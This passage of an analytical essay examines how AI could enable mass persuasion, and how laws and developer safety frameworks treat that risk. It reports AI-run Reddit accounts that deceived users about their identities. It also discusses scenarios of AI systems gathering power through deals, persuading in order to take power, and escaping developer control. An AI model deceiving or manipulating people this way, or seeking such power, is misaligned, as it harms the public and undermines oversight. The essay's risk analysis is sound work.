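The same interview describes research at Clemson University on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The researchers followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely try to change what they believe. If people spend a week discussing an invented scandal, they may spend less time discussing the war, even if hardly anyone believes the scandal. A survey of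 opinions about Ukraine could completely miss this shift in attention.

A covert test on Reddit suggests that dishonest AI can also be more persuasive than honest AI. Researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of real users. In a similar OpenAI test, where paid raters judged written arguments, GPT-4o did better than only about 78% of people. The Reddit accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lying may make it more realistic, since a propagandist would lie too. However, people on this forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to get their attention first.

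Some influence may be hidden, so the midterms aren't proof that AI persuasion is harmless. But that possibility isn't evidence of large hidden effects, and the eight-week study found only a very small one. Influence on the scale of a catastrophe would also have to change what people do. If a campaign made millions of people refuse a vaccine, the effects would eventually show up in hospital records, although that might be too late to prevent the deaths.

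### Estimating the effect on a whole population

A rough calculation shows why the same persuasive ability can matter very little in one channel and more in another:

population effect = reach × uptake × effect × persistence

Reach is the share of the population that the channel could contact, and uptake is the share of those people who take in the message. Effect is the average change, in percentage points, among those who take it in, and persistence is the fraction of that change that remains at the time of measurement.

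Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts every adult in a country and 1.7% reply. If those who reply shift by about 13 points, as participants in the experiments did, average agreement among all adults rises by 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points. In the contest with human experts, about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the same share remained here, the 0.2-point rise would shrink to about 0.03 points.

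Suppose 40% of adults use the same assistant and its answers on one subject are slightly slanted, enough to move each user by 2 points. The population effect is 0.4 × 1 × 2 × 1, or 0.8 points. This is nearly four times the effect of the texts, although the effect on each person is less than a sixth as large.

| Channel | Reach | Uptake | Effect on each person (points) | Persistence | Population effect (points) |
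|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot texts, immediately afterwards | 100% | 1.7% | 13 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Chatbot texts, five to ten months later | 100% | 1.7% | 13 | 15% | 0.03 |
| Slightly slanted assistant | 40% | 100% | 2 | 100% | 0.8 |

The figures for the assistant are invented, and the 2 points may be generous. Covert persuasion in the eight-week study had an effect of only about 1 point, averaged over everyone in the group. If 40% of adults used the assistant, that would be 0.4 points across the population. The estimate for the texts is also generous. If the 10–20% of repliers who stayed for an hour or more changed as much as the people in the experiments, and the rest did not change, the immediate effect would be 0.02 to 0.04 points.

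The assistant's main advantage is that its influence need not fade, because people keep coming back. Suppose its answers add 2 points every month and 40% of the accumulated change survives to the next month, close to the share the 2025 study of 19 models found for GPT-4o. The change just after each month's answers then levels off at 2/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.3 points among users and 1.3 points across the whole population. But this assumes that a repeated argument works as well as a new one, which is doubtful.

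An effect of this size could decide a close election. If 0.8% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by 1.6 points, and the polling errors of 2026 were large enough to hide such a change. The same effect would be far too small to make a population accept a tyranny it opposed. The formula leaves out rivals' replies, so it is least reliable where several assistants or campaigns compete.

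### Why control matters most for catastrophe

Lower costs help all sides. If a government and its opponents can both produce twice as much propaganda for the same money, they still compete for the same hours of people's attention. Groups that previously could not afford to spread their message at all gain the most, and some of them may want to incite violence. In Rwanda, though, broadcasts were deadly because militias and a state were ready to use them, and cheaper propaganda does not give a group the support of militias or a state.

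AI assistants give persuaders a better way to reach people, but a slanted assistant has less influence when its users can easily compare it with another. Some users will ask a rival assistant and get a different answer. Others will notice the slant and leave; participants in the eight-week study became less willing to keep using the covert chatbot.

Control is more dangerous because it could remove that competition. Suppose one government decided what every widely used assistant in its country could say. It could slant the answers on any subject, leave out inconvenient events, and stop the assistants from helping anyone write a critical article or organise a protest. It could do this even if AI were not much better at arguing than it is today. Few of the students in Chen and Yang's experiment looked for censored news without encouragement, and people who had a fluent answer to every question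 would have even less reason to look. Permanent one-party rule depends on stopping rivals from gaining a following, and control over assistants could help a government do that.

Central control of AI assistants could also make a leader's mistake deadlier. When Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa withheld AIDS drugs, activists who knew the drugs worked went to court. A president who shared Mbeki's doubts and controlled the country's AI assistants could use them to tell millions of patients, in private and in their own languages, that the drugs were poison. Fewer people might then know that the drugs worked and go to court to get them.

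So far, no assistant has had that kind of monopoly worldwide. In 2025, Grok's users could compare its answers with those of other chatbots, and journalists were free to report what it said. A government would already need a good deal of power to force every assistant in a country to follow its line, so control of assistants seems more likely to help a tyranny last than to create one. But a company in a free country could reach a similar position without force if most people came to rely on its assistant because it was useful, and its owner began to slant the answers only afterwards.

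## What limits mass persuasion

Most attempts at mass persuasion fail. People distrust strangers, hear opposing views, and often learn from experience that somebody has misled them. These limits are the main reason to think that the harms of propaganda are serious but bounded. However, each depends on conditions that a powerful sponsor might be able to remove.

### Suspicion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than scholars have usually assumed. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he starts from an argument by the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague that animal communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners usually lost by listening, evolution would favour those who stopped. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can rely on this as a sign of fitness because a lame gazelle couldn't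 do it. A foetus has no reliable way to show its mother how much food it needs, so the two produce huge amounts of opposing hormones that leave the supply about where it would have been anyway.

Mercier argues that because humans rely on communication far more than other apes do, they must be good at checking it, an ability he calls "open vigilance". He explains in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) that people tend to reject messages that clash with what they already believe. A good argument can overcome this, and so can a speaker who seems both well informed and well disposed towards the listener. Advertisements and party broadcasts have neither advantage, because there is little time to argue and the audience knows that the sponsor wants something.

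Mercier also reinterprets some famous evidence of gullibility. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, a scientist told volunteers to give someone what looked like dangerous electric shocks, and about 60% continued to the strongest shock. But the volunteers who suspected a trick were the most likely to obey, and only about a quarter of those with no doubts obeyed. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners and made them study communism for hours. Only 21 American prisoners chose to stay with their captors after the armistice, and most of them later left China.

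The evolutionary argument is good evidence that people are not gullible about everything, but it is weak evidence about how often deception works. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Evolution could favor listening to others as long as it helped on average, even if it occasionally led to disastrous mistakes.

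People are also less careful about beliefs that do not harm them if wrong. Mercier separates intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour directly, from reflective ones, which people may hold just as confidently but hardly act on. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents is usually too frightened to talk, whereas people who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 give public talks about it and do not behave as if the CIA might kill them. Mercier admits that reflective beliefs can have dramatic social consequences even when they are harmless to the believer. A voter's false belief that a minority is plotting against the country might harm the minority without ever harming the voter.

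Suspicion gives little protection against a source that people have good reason to trust. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it would be in people's interest to believe an AI system that gave excellent advice on almost everything, and that they would find it hard to notice the few times its advice was bad. On this view, the usual picture of a persuader as a pushy salesman is misleading. A commenter asks what catastrophic belief such a system could instil that human advisers could not, and expects developers to control what their systems say about the biggest questions. The challenge is reasonable, but it assumes that the developers can be trusted.

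Affection is another source of trust. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in China, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to the company's own research, cited in *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside warn that a companion chatbot might ask someone what they thought of a political debate, then gently cast doubt on one of the candidates.

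### Small effects of political campaigns

American election campaigns offer a test of whether suspicion limits persuasion, because they spend billions of dollars on voters who know the campaigns want their votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments by other researchers with nine of their own. These experiments compared voters who received campaign mail, phone calls or visits with similar voters who did not. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. The best estimate for television and online advertising was also zero, but there was less evidence for it.

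Campaigns did change minds in some circumstances. Contacting voters many months before an election often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day, and the same methods usually stopped working as the vote approached. Campaigns could also persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party labels on the ballot to rely on. Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a general election campaign, most voters can rely on their party and have already heard whatever a leaflet could tell them.

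The researchers in these experiments chose at random who received the leaflet, and the opposing campaign had no way to send its reply only to those people, so the zero cannot be explained by two campaigns cancelling each other out. The result measures what one more message adds after both sides have campaigned, not what would happen if one side stopped. The change in control of German radio in 1933 comes closer to that situation, and Adena and colleagues found a substantial effect there.

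*The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) found no type of sponsor, viewer or message that gave political advertisements a large effect. Its 59 experiments, run in weekly rounds during the 2016 presidential election, tested 49 advertisements on a total of 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. Coppock nevertheless says in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Yale's announcement of the study, that effects this small could decide a close election.

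Campaigns can persuade more people by identifying those who respond. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade people, but that experiments can identify the better ones. Most of the benefit goes to campaigns with enough money to show those advertisements widely. A propagandist may also only need some people not to vote. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* points out that studies reporting only the average effect of online campaigns can miss their effects on targeted groups.

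Attacks sometimes help their target. *(How) did attack advertisements increase Affordable Care Act enrollments?* found that states with more spending on advertisements against President Obama's health insurance law in 2014 had higher enrolment under it. States differ in many ways, so the advertisements may not have caused this. But in an experiment with 300 people, attack advertisements made viewers curious enough to look for more information, and those who learned more became more supportive of the law. If a government had censored other views, they would have found only more attacks on the law.

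### Rival messages and AI assistants

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that a town's only newspaper can print a falsehood without much risk, but where there are several, the others will expose it. He also describes how governments avoid this kind of exposure. By late in the Second World War, he says, the Nazis could no longer get Germans to believe their propaganda, so they tried to discredit the BBC instead. He thinks Russia's main success at home since it invaded Ukraine has been to stop foreign media from changing people's minds. Many Russians already had a poor opinion of Ukraine, and those who take little interest in the news need only one official channel, which they would watch anyway.

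AI might strengthen competition by giving everyone their own defense against manipulation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun expects that an AI system trying to persuade someone will have to go through that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

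The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another guest, thinks that AI cannot be kept safe permanently and that an existential mistake, unlike a cybersecurity failure, leaves no second chance. According to Koçak and colleagues, he and LeCun agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

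How much a filter's failures matter depends on what gets through. Suppose someone is sent 20 manipulative messages a day and the assistant stops 99.9% of them, so about seven a year still arrive. If each moves the person's opinion slightly and the effect fades within months, they will achieve very little. But one message could be enough if it persuaded a minister to sign away an emergency power that nobody could take back.

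LeCun's comparison also assumes that the assistant works for its user. An email company gains nothing from letting junk mail through, but the owner of an assistant, or a government, may want to slant its answers. People would need assistants from competing suppliers and a way to detect when one had been changed to work against its users.

### Correction by experience

In December 1799, doctors treating George Washington for a throat infection drained about two and a half litres of his blood, roughly half of what an adult has, and he died. Bloodletting lasted for many centuries in Europe, where ancient physicians had recommended it. But the prestige of those physicians can't fully explain the practice, because about a third of the world's cultures have used it, including many that had never heard of them, as Mercier told 80,000 Hours.

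Experience can correct a belief only if being wrong leads to a visibly different result, soon enough for people to connect the two. Bloodletting could survive because most patients recover on their own, so almost any treatment appears to work. Holy water can appear to cure a cold for the same reason, but hardly anyone believes it repairs computers, because a broken computer stays broken.

Among the Xhosa in 1857 and the Chinese in 1960, false beliefs were corrected only after the food was gone. Moral and religious beliefs may never be tested, so a sponsor who wants a belief to last has reason to choose one of these.

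### A mathematical limit on selected evidence

Even an honest sponsor can mislead by choosing which evidence to collect. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much this can sway a perfectly rational audience. In their model, the sponsor can design any investigation but must report the result truthfully, and the audience knows how the investigation works.

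Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation, and 30 people after a perfectly accurate one. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and can get more with a biased investigation. It reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant reported as guilty is then 50% likely to be guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent.

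No investigation can do better, because the audience's average belief after the message has to equal its belief before it. The average runs over all the messages that might have arrived, weighted by their probabilities. If people could predict that a message would make them more confident on average, they should already be more confident. Let p be the belief beforehand, t the belief required for action, and q the chance that the message raises belief to t or higher. Belief cannot fall below zero in the remaining cases, so

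p ≥ q × t + (1 − q) × 0, and therefore q ≤ p/t

For the prosecutor, this gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Suppose instead that people think there is a 1% chance that their neighbours are plotting to kill them, and would attack only if they were 95% sure. The chance of persuading them to attack is at most 0.01/0.95, or about 1%. Repetition does not raise this limit, because it applies to all the messages the sender will ever send combined.

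The limit is stricter still for a false claim. Of the 1.05% chance of success, one percentage point comes from cases in which the plot is real. That leaves about 0.05 points for the 99% of cases in which it is not real, so a propagandist with an invented plot would succeed at most once in about 1,900 attempts. This limits the probability of success, not the share of the population persuaded. If everyone hears the same broadcast and starts with the same beliefs, either all of them will be persuaded or none will.

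The limit no longer holds when audiences do not know how a sponsor selected the evidence, as is often the case. Suppose a suspicious incident occurs in 90% of villages if there is a plot and in 30% if there is not. Someone who hears about one incident and assumes the reporter picked the village at random should triple the odds of a plot. Seven such reports would turn odds of 1 to 99 into about 22 to 1, or a 96% belief. A propagandist who looked into 23 villages would expect to find about seven incidents even if there were no plot, and could report those seven truthfully while keeping quiet about the other 16 villages.

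Propaganda can also lower the belief people require before they act by changing what they want. If attacking an innocent neighbour seems 19 times as bad as failing to stop a guilty one, the required belief is 19/20, or 95%. If propaganda makes people care so little about their neighbours' lives that they would act on a 10% suspicion, the limit rises from about 1% to 10%. At a required belief of 1%, they would attack without any new evidence. RTLM's threats and promises of impunity worked partly in this way.

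### The dispute over online misinformation

In June 2024 *Nature* published two opposing articles on how much harm online misinformation does. Ceren Budak and co-authors argued that public debate exaggerates how much misinformation people see, how much algorithms are responsible for that exposure, and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarisation. In the research they reviewed, most people saw little false or inflammatory content, and exposure was concentrated in a small group already strongly motivated to look for it. This fits Mercier's view that false news mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

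Ullrich Ecker and co-authors argued that misinformation is a serious threat to democracy and that efforts to counter it are justified. They defended researchers whom critics had portrayed as unelected judges of truth. They pointed out that some facts are beyond reasonable dispute, including that there was no widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. The false belief that there was such fraud helped bring a crowd to the Capitol in January 2021.

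Both can be right about the cases they emphasise. A few thousand committed people were enough for the attack on the Capitol, and a group that small would barely change average exposure. Budak and her co-authors also wanted platforms to concentrate on this extreme group, where they thought the risk of harm was greatest. Estimates of harm also depend on what is counted. In the study of vaccine content on Facebook, which Duncan Watts co-wrote, as he did Budak's article, misleading but unflagged stories did far more harm in total than flagged falsehoods.

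Low average exposure is reassuring mainly about countries with many competing sources, so it is limited evidence against a global catastrophe. Budak and her co-authors noted that most of the data come from the United States and Western Europe, and that the harms may be worse elsewhere.

### Persuasion that benefits the listener

All these limits apply to messages that are false or against the listener's interests. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find something that really is good for them and show them the evidence. Suspicion and experience don't protect people from this kind of persuasion, because checking the claim confirms it.

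His example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The position carried little formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson noticed that allocating committee places largely by seniority left many senators on committees they did not want. He considered all 203 places open to trade, persuaded senators to swap, and earned a favour from each one he helped. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed a vote to go a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but kept accepting his deals.

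Binder thinks an AI system could do this with far more people and find deals that no human would notice. Each person would gain from their own deal, though they might all prefer that the system not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit and barely slow the system down, since everyone else could still accept. Competing AI systems might offer better terms, and a "guardian-angel" AI might negotiate for each user. But Binder doubts the competition would stay even, because a slightly better system could use its gains to extend its lead.

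This is a good account of how someone could gather power without deceiving anyone, but it is less clear that the power would last. Johnson's influence over senators depended heavily on his position. When he became vice-president in 1961 and tried to keep chairing the Democratic senators' meetings, enough of them objected that he gave up. Such deals change what people do more than what they believe, so they matter for mass persuasion mainly because they could give one company or government control of the channels that everyone uses.

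### Whether AI could become superhumanly persuasive

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, points out that an AI system would be superhuman at persuasion if it were substantially better than people such as Bill Clinton in politics, Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Muhammad in founding a religious movement. It would not need a form of words that hijacks the brain. Linch thinks such a system is reasonably likely in the near future.

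A contributor to the forum discussion *Slightly super persuasion will do* doubts that AI will soon be better than humans at persuasion. Persuasive people have probably had more children for a very long time, so evolution has had far more opportunity to improve human persuasion than human mathematics. AI may therefore have less room to surpass people at persuasion. But people evolved to persuade small groups they knew, and nobody can hold a million conversations at once and learn from all of them, as an AI system could. The contributor admits that AI's success at changing minds on Reddit is a reason to think the evolutionary argument may be wrong.

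An AI's success in a negotiation game provides a little evidence for Linch's view. In the board game Diplomacy, players make private agreements and can betray each other. Burtell and Woodside report that in 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who did not know that one of the players was an AI. But a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so training an AI to play one is much easier than training it to lead a political movement.

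Linch concedes that AI has had little effect outside experiments so far, and that people whose work depends on persuasion seem to use AI only about as much as other office workers. If AI already matched these professionals at much of their work, they should have adopted it as eagerly as programmers have. Linch wrote most of the article before reports in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do that research without people.

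Linch is mostly concerned about AI systems that use persuasion to take power, but also describes two ways persuasion could be catastrophic without a takeover. Persuasive AI could be a risk factor if it left people with false beliefs that made them worse at managing the arrival of superhuman AI. It could also lock in preferences that people would have rejected after better reflection. This would be much closer to a catastrophe in its own right, because the altered preferences would themselves be the harm. However, the change would have to be permanent and affect most of humanity.

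### When the brakes would fail together

Persuasion could escape all these limits only if four conditions held at the same time. One sponsor would have to control the channels through which people learn about the world, or rivals would counter its message. People would also have to lack alternatives such as foreign news, an independent assistant or another country to go to. Otherwise the most doubtful would turn to them, and some would tell the others what they had found. People would have to be unable to check the belief against experience, at least until the damage was done. And exposure would have to last for years, because the effect of a single conversation or campaign mostly fades.

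Each condition is hard to meet, but they are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of being met in a large country this century. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But a government that controls every channel can also stop people from leaving, choose which beliefs to teach and keep teaching them. If meeting the first condition raised the chance of each of the others to 50%, the chance of all four would be 0.1 × 0.5³, or one in 80.

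North Korea probably comes closest today to shutting out outside information, and even there it is hard to tell how much people believe. A North Korean official once announced that the country's leader could teleport. Mercier suggests that such officials flatter the leader absurdly because ordinary praise no longer proves their loyalty, and that they would be astonished to see him teleport. Many North Koreans have also watched smuggled South Korean television dramas, at great risk, so some outside information still gets in.

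Beliefs that kill many people quickly don't fit these conditions well, because the deaths are evidence that something is wrong. The harm would have to be delayed, as it was with smoking, or fall on people whom the believers had learned to ignore. No similar evidence would count against a belief about who deserves to rule or whose suffering counts, so such a belief could meet all four conditions for generations.

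## Where laws, AI developers and experts draw the line

A belief about who deserves to rule could ruin a society's future without killing anyone. Under the main American laws on advanced AI, using AI to spread such a belief would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if the campaign succeeded. The EU's rules treat large-scale manipulation as a serious danger whether or not anyone dies. AI developers also disagree with each other, and OpenAI takes different positions in two of its documents.

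### Deaths and damage in California and New York

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the model must also cause the harm by helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight", or evading the developer's control.

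The minimum of fifty deaths is very low, one 200,000th of the ten-million threshold for a global catastrophe. Propaganda falls outside the definition mainly because of the list of causes. If a sponsor used an AI system to turn people against a vaccine and 20,000 of them died, the death toll would be 400 times the minimum. But a person would have directed the campaign, and talking people out of a vaccine is not on the list. A modern station like RTLM that used AI to write its broadcasts would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. If a governing party used AI to convince voters that elections should end permanently, there might be no deaths or damage to count.

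SB 53 might cover the vaccine campaign if an AI system escaped its developer's control and ran it by itself, provided that a court accepted thousands of separate deaths as one incident. The law might also cover an unsupervised AI system that tricked the public out of $2 billion, because the listed crimes include theft, but it might not cover a huge political lie.

According to Goodwin's summary, the law also excludes information that is already publicly accessible. This makes sense for weapons, since a model adds little danger by repeating instructions from a library book, but less sense for propaganda, where the claims are often already public and the AI's contribution is to select them and deliver them to millions of people. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A state has little power over the federal government anyway, but this exclusion leaves out the kind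 of sponsor best placed to make propaganda permanent, a national government.

New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, originally covered "critical harm", which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or very large financial damage. Lawmakers then amended the act to use the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the incidents developers must report include a model using "deceptive techniques" to get round its own developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, so deceiving the public is not enough by itself.

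### Harmful manipulation in the EU code

AI developers can choose to sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and sets no minimum number of deaths. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that developers also have to consider broader types of risk, including harm to fundamental rights and to democratic processes.

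The campaign to end elections would therefore qualify if it distorted what voters believed. The case is less clear if the party argued openly and made only true statements, because whether that is ordinary politics or manipulation depends on how people interpret "distortion".

| Invented campaign | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A party uses AI to persuade voters to end elections; nobody dies | No | Yes, if it distorts their beliefs |
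| A sponsor uses AI to turn people against a vaccine; 20,000 die | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control and runs the vaccine campaign itself | Possibly, if the deaths count as one incident | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI system tricks the public out of $2 billion | Possibly, as theft | Probably |

Qualifying has modest consequences, however. Developers must identify how manipulation might happen and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. The code does not punish whoever runs a manipulation campaign, and developers have wide freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act.

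### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities to test for before it releases a model. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion. A model would reach the highest risk level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion, two levels below Critical.

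OpenAI removed its persuasion category in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two reasons. Many of the problems persuasion poses need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-made content. The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

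The five criteria require a plausible route to severe harm, an ability that can be measured, and harm that is severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is "net new" if nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion fails, and it seems to depend on the kind of propaganda. Permanent one-party rule is by definition impossible to remedy, but it might not count as severe because it need not cause deaths or economic damage. A campaign against a medicine could easily be severe enough, judging by the deaths from South Africa's delay in providing AIDS drugs. But its effects would build up slowly, and a government that changed its mind could prevent many of the deaths. Measurement is a problem in both cases. Experiments can show precisely how far a model shifts opinions in conversation, but these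 results have so far been poor predictors of what happens in elections.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he thinks OpenAI is still responsible for its own models. This objection is strong for the most extreme persuasive abilities. Society would also have to respond to a new pathogen, and OpenAI still tests whether its models could help someone make one. If a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, it would be odd to release it and rely on content labels. No model is known to come close to that level, so dropping the category has probably done little harm so far. But OpenAI could be slower to notice if one got there.

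OpenAI did not reverse the decision in 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, still lists only three tracked categories: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security.

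But OpenAI also has legal obligations in California and the EU. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets them, and this document does list harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI divides each of the other three risks into tiers based on what a model can do, but it has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring how people use a model after release often works better against manipulation than testing the model beforehand.

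Monitoring suits some cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described how the company banned Russian accounts promoting a supposed expert community in Israel. The community's website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The deception was about who was speaking, which no test of the model's persuasiveness would have revealed, and the campaign seems to have reached few people. But OpenAI cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. Monitoring users also would not help if OpenAI itself, or a government that could give it orders, decided to slant ChatGPT's answers.

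### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction five months after OpenAI. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), it added a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, DeepMind has to review the evidence that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. An update in April 2026 added lower thresholds in some areas, to detect less extreme risks sooner.

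DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so a model could reach it before anyone was hurt. For example, if a model gave a propagandist a 1% chance of causing a million deaths, the expected harm would be 10,000 deaths. But changing people's beliefs would not meet the threshold unless it led to further harm. A peaceful slide into permanent one-party rule would qualify only if DeepMind counted the loss of political freedom as severe harm, which is unclear from its announcement.

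Anthropic took a position between the two in October 2024. It acknowledged in its equivalent framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it made no commitments about them, saying researchers did not yet understand the ability well enough. It has since revised the policy. As a signatory of the EU code, Anthropic also has to assess harmful manipulation.

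OpenAI and DeepMind disagree mainly about whether a model's persuasive ability is a useful warning sign. If danger depends mostly on who controls the model and how many people it reaches, as the 2026 midterms suggest, a threshold based on ability will miss much of the danger. But ability is the part a developer can measure before release, and a developer that tests it can still monitor misuse later.

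### What the expert rankings measure

Surveys tend to place manipulation of opinion near the top of the list of dangers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Of those who did, 86% said the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. Fewer, 73%, said so about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

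Concern mixes likelihood with severity, so this does not mean that researchers expected deepfakes to kill more people than engineered viruses. Someone who is certain that AI will spread falsehoods, and gives an engineered pandemic a 2% chance, might reasonably be more concerned about the falsehoods even if the pandemic would be far worse. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was about 5%, but the survey did not separate persuasion from other causes.

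The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government, academia and elsewhere. They ranked misinformation and disinformation the second most severe risk over the next two years, behind economic confrontation between countries, and the fourth over the next ten. Asked to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, about 7% chose misinformation and 18% chose economic confrontation. The Forum counts anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources as a global risk, so neither question is specifically about catastrophes that kill ten million people.

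Other experts have described the danger without ranking it. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, discussed persuasive AI alongside bioterrorism and the concentration of power. It argued that such AI could weaken people's shared sense of reality and help a regime entrench itself. The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that people were using AI for manipulation but that this was not yet widespread. The campaigns that Iran and China ran with hundreds of AI agents became public only later that year.

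None of these sources estimates the probability that mass persuasion alone will cause a global catastrophe. They are better evidence that experts take manipulation seriously than that experts expect it to kill millions of people or make a tyranny permanent.

### The cost of each kind of threshold

Officials can check a threshold based on deaths afterwards, it applies equally to every political party, and nobody has to rule on which opinions are false. But it gives no weight to the most dangerous outcome of persuasion, a global dictatorship. In the earlier example, humanity would lose almost all the expected value of its future under such a dictatorship, even if nobody died. Counting only single incidents also leaves out slow harm, such as that from smoking, which has no single day or event to investigate.

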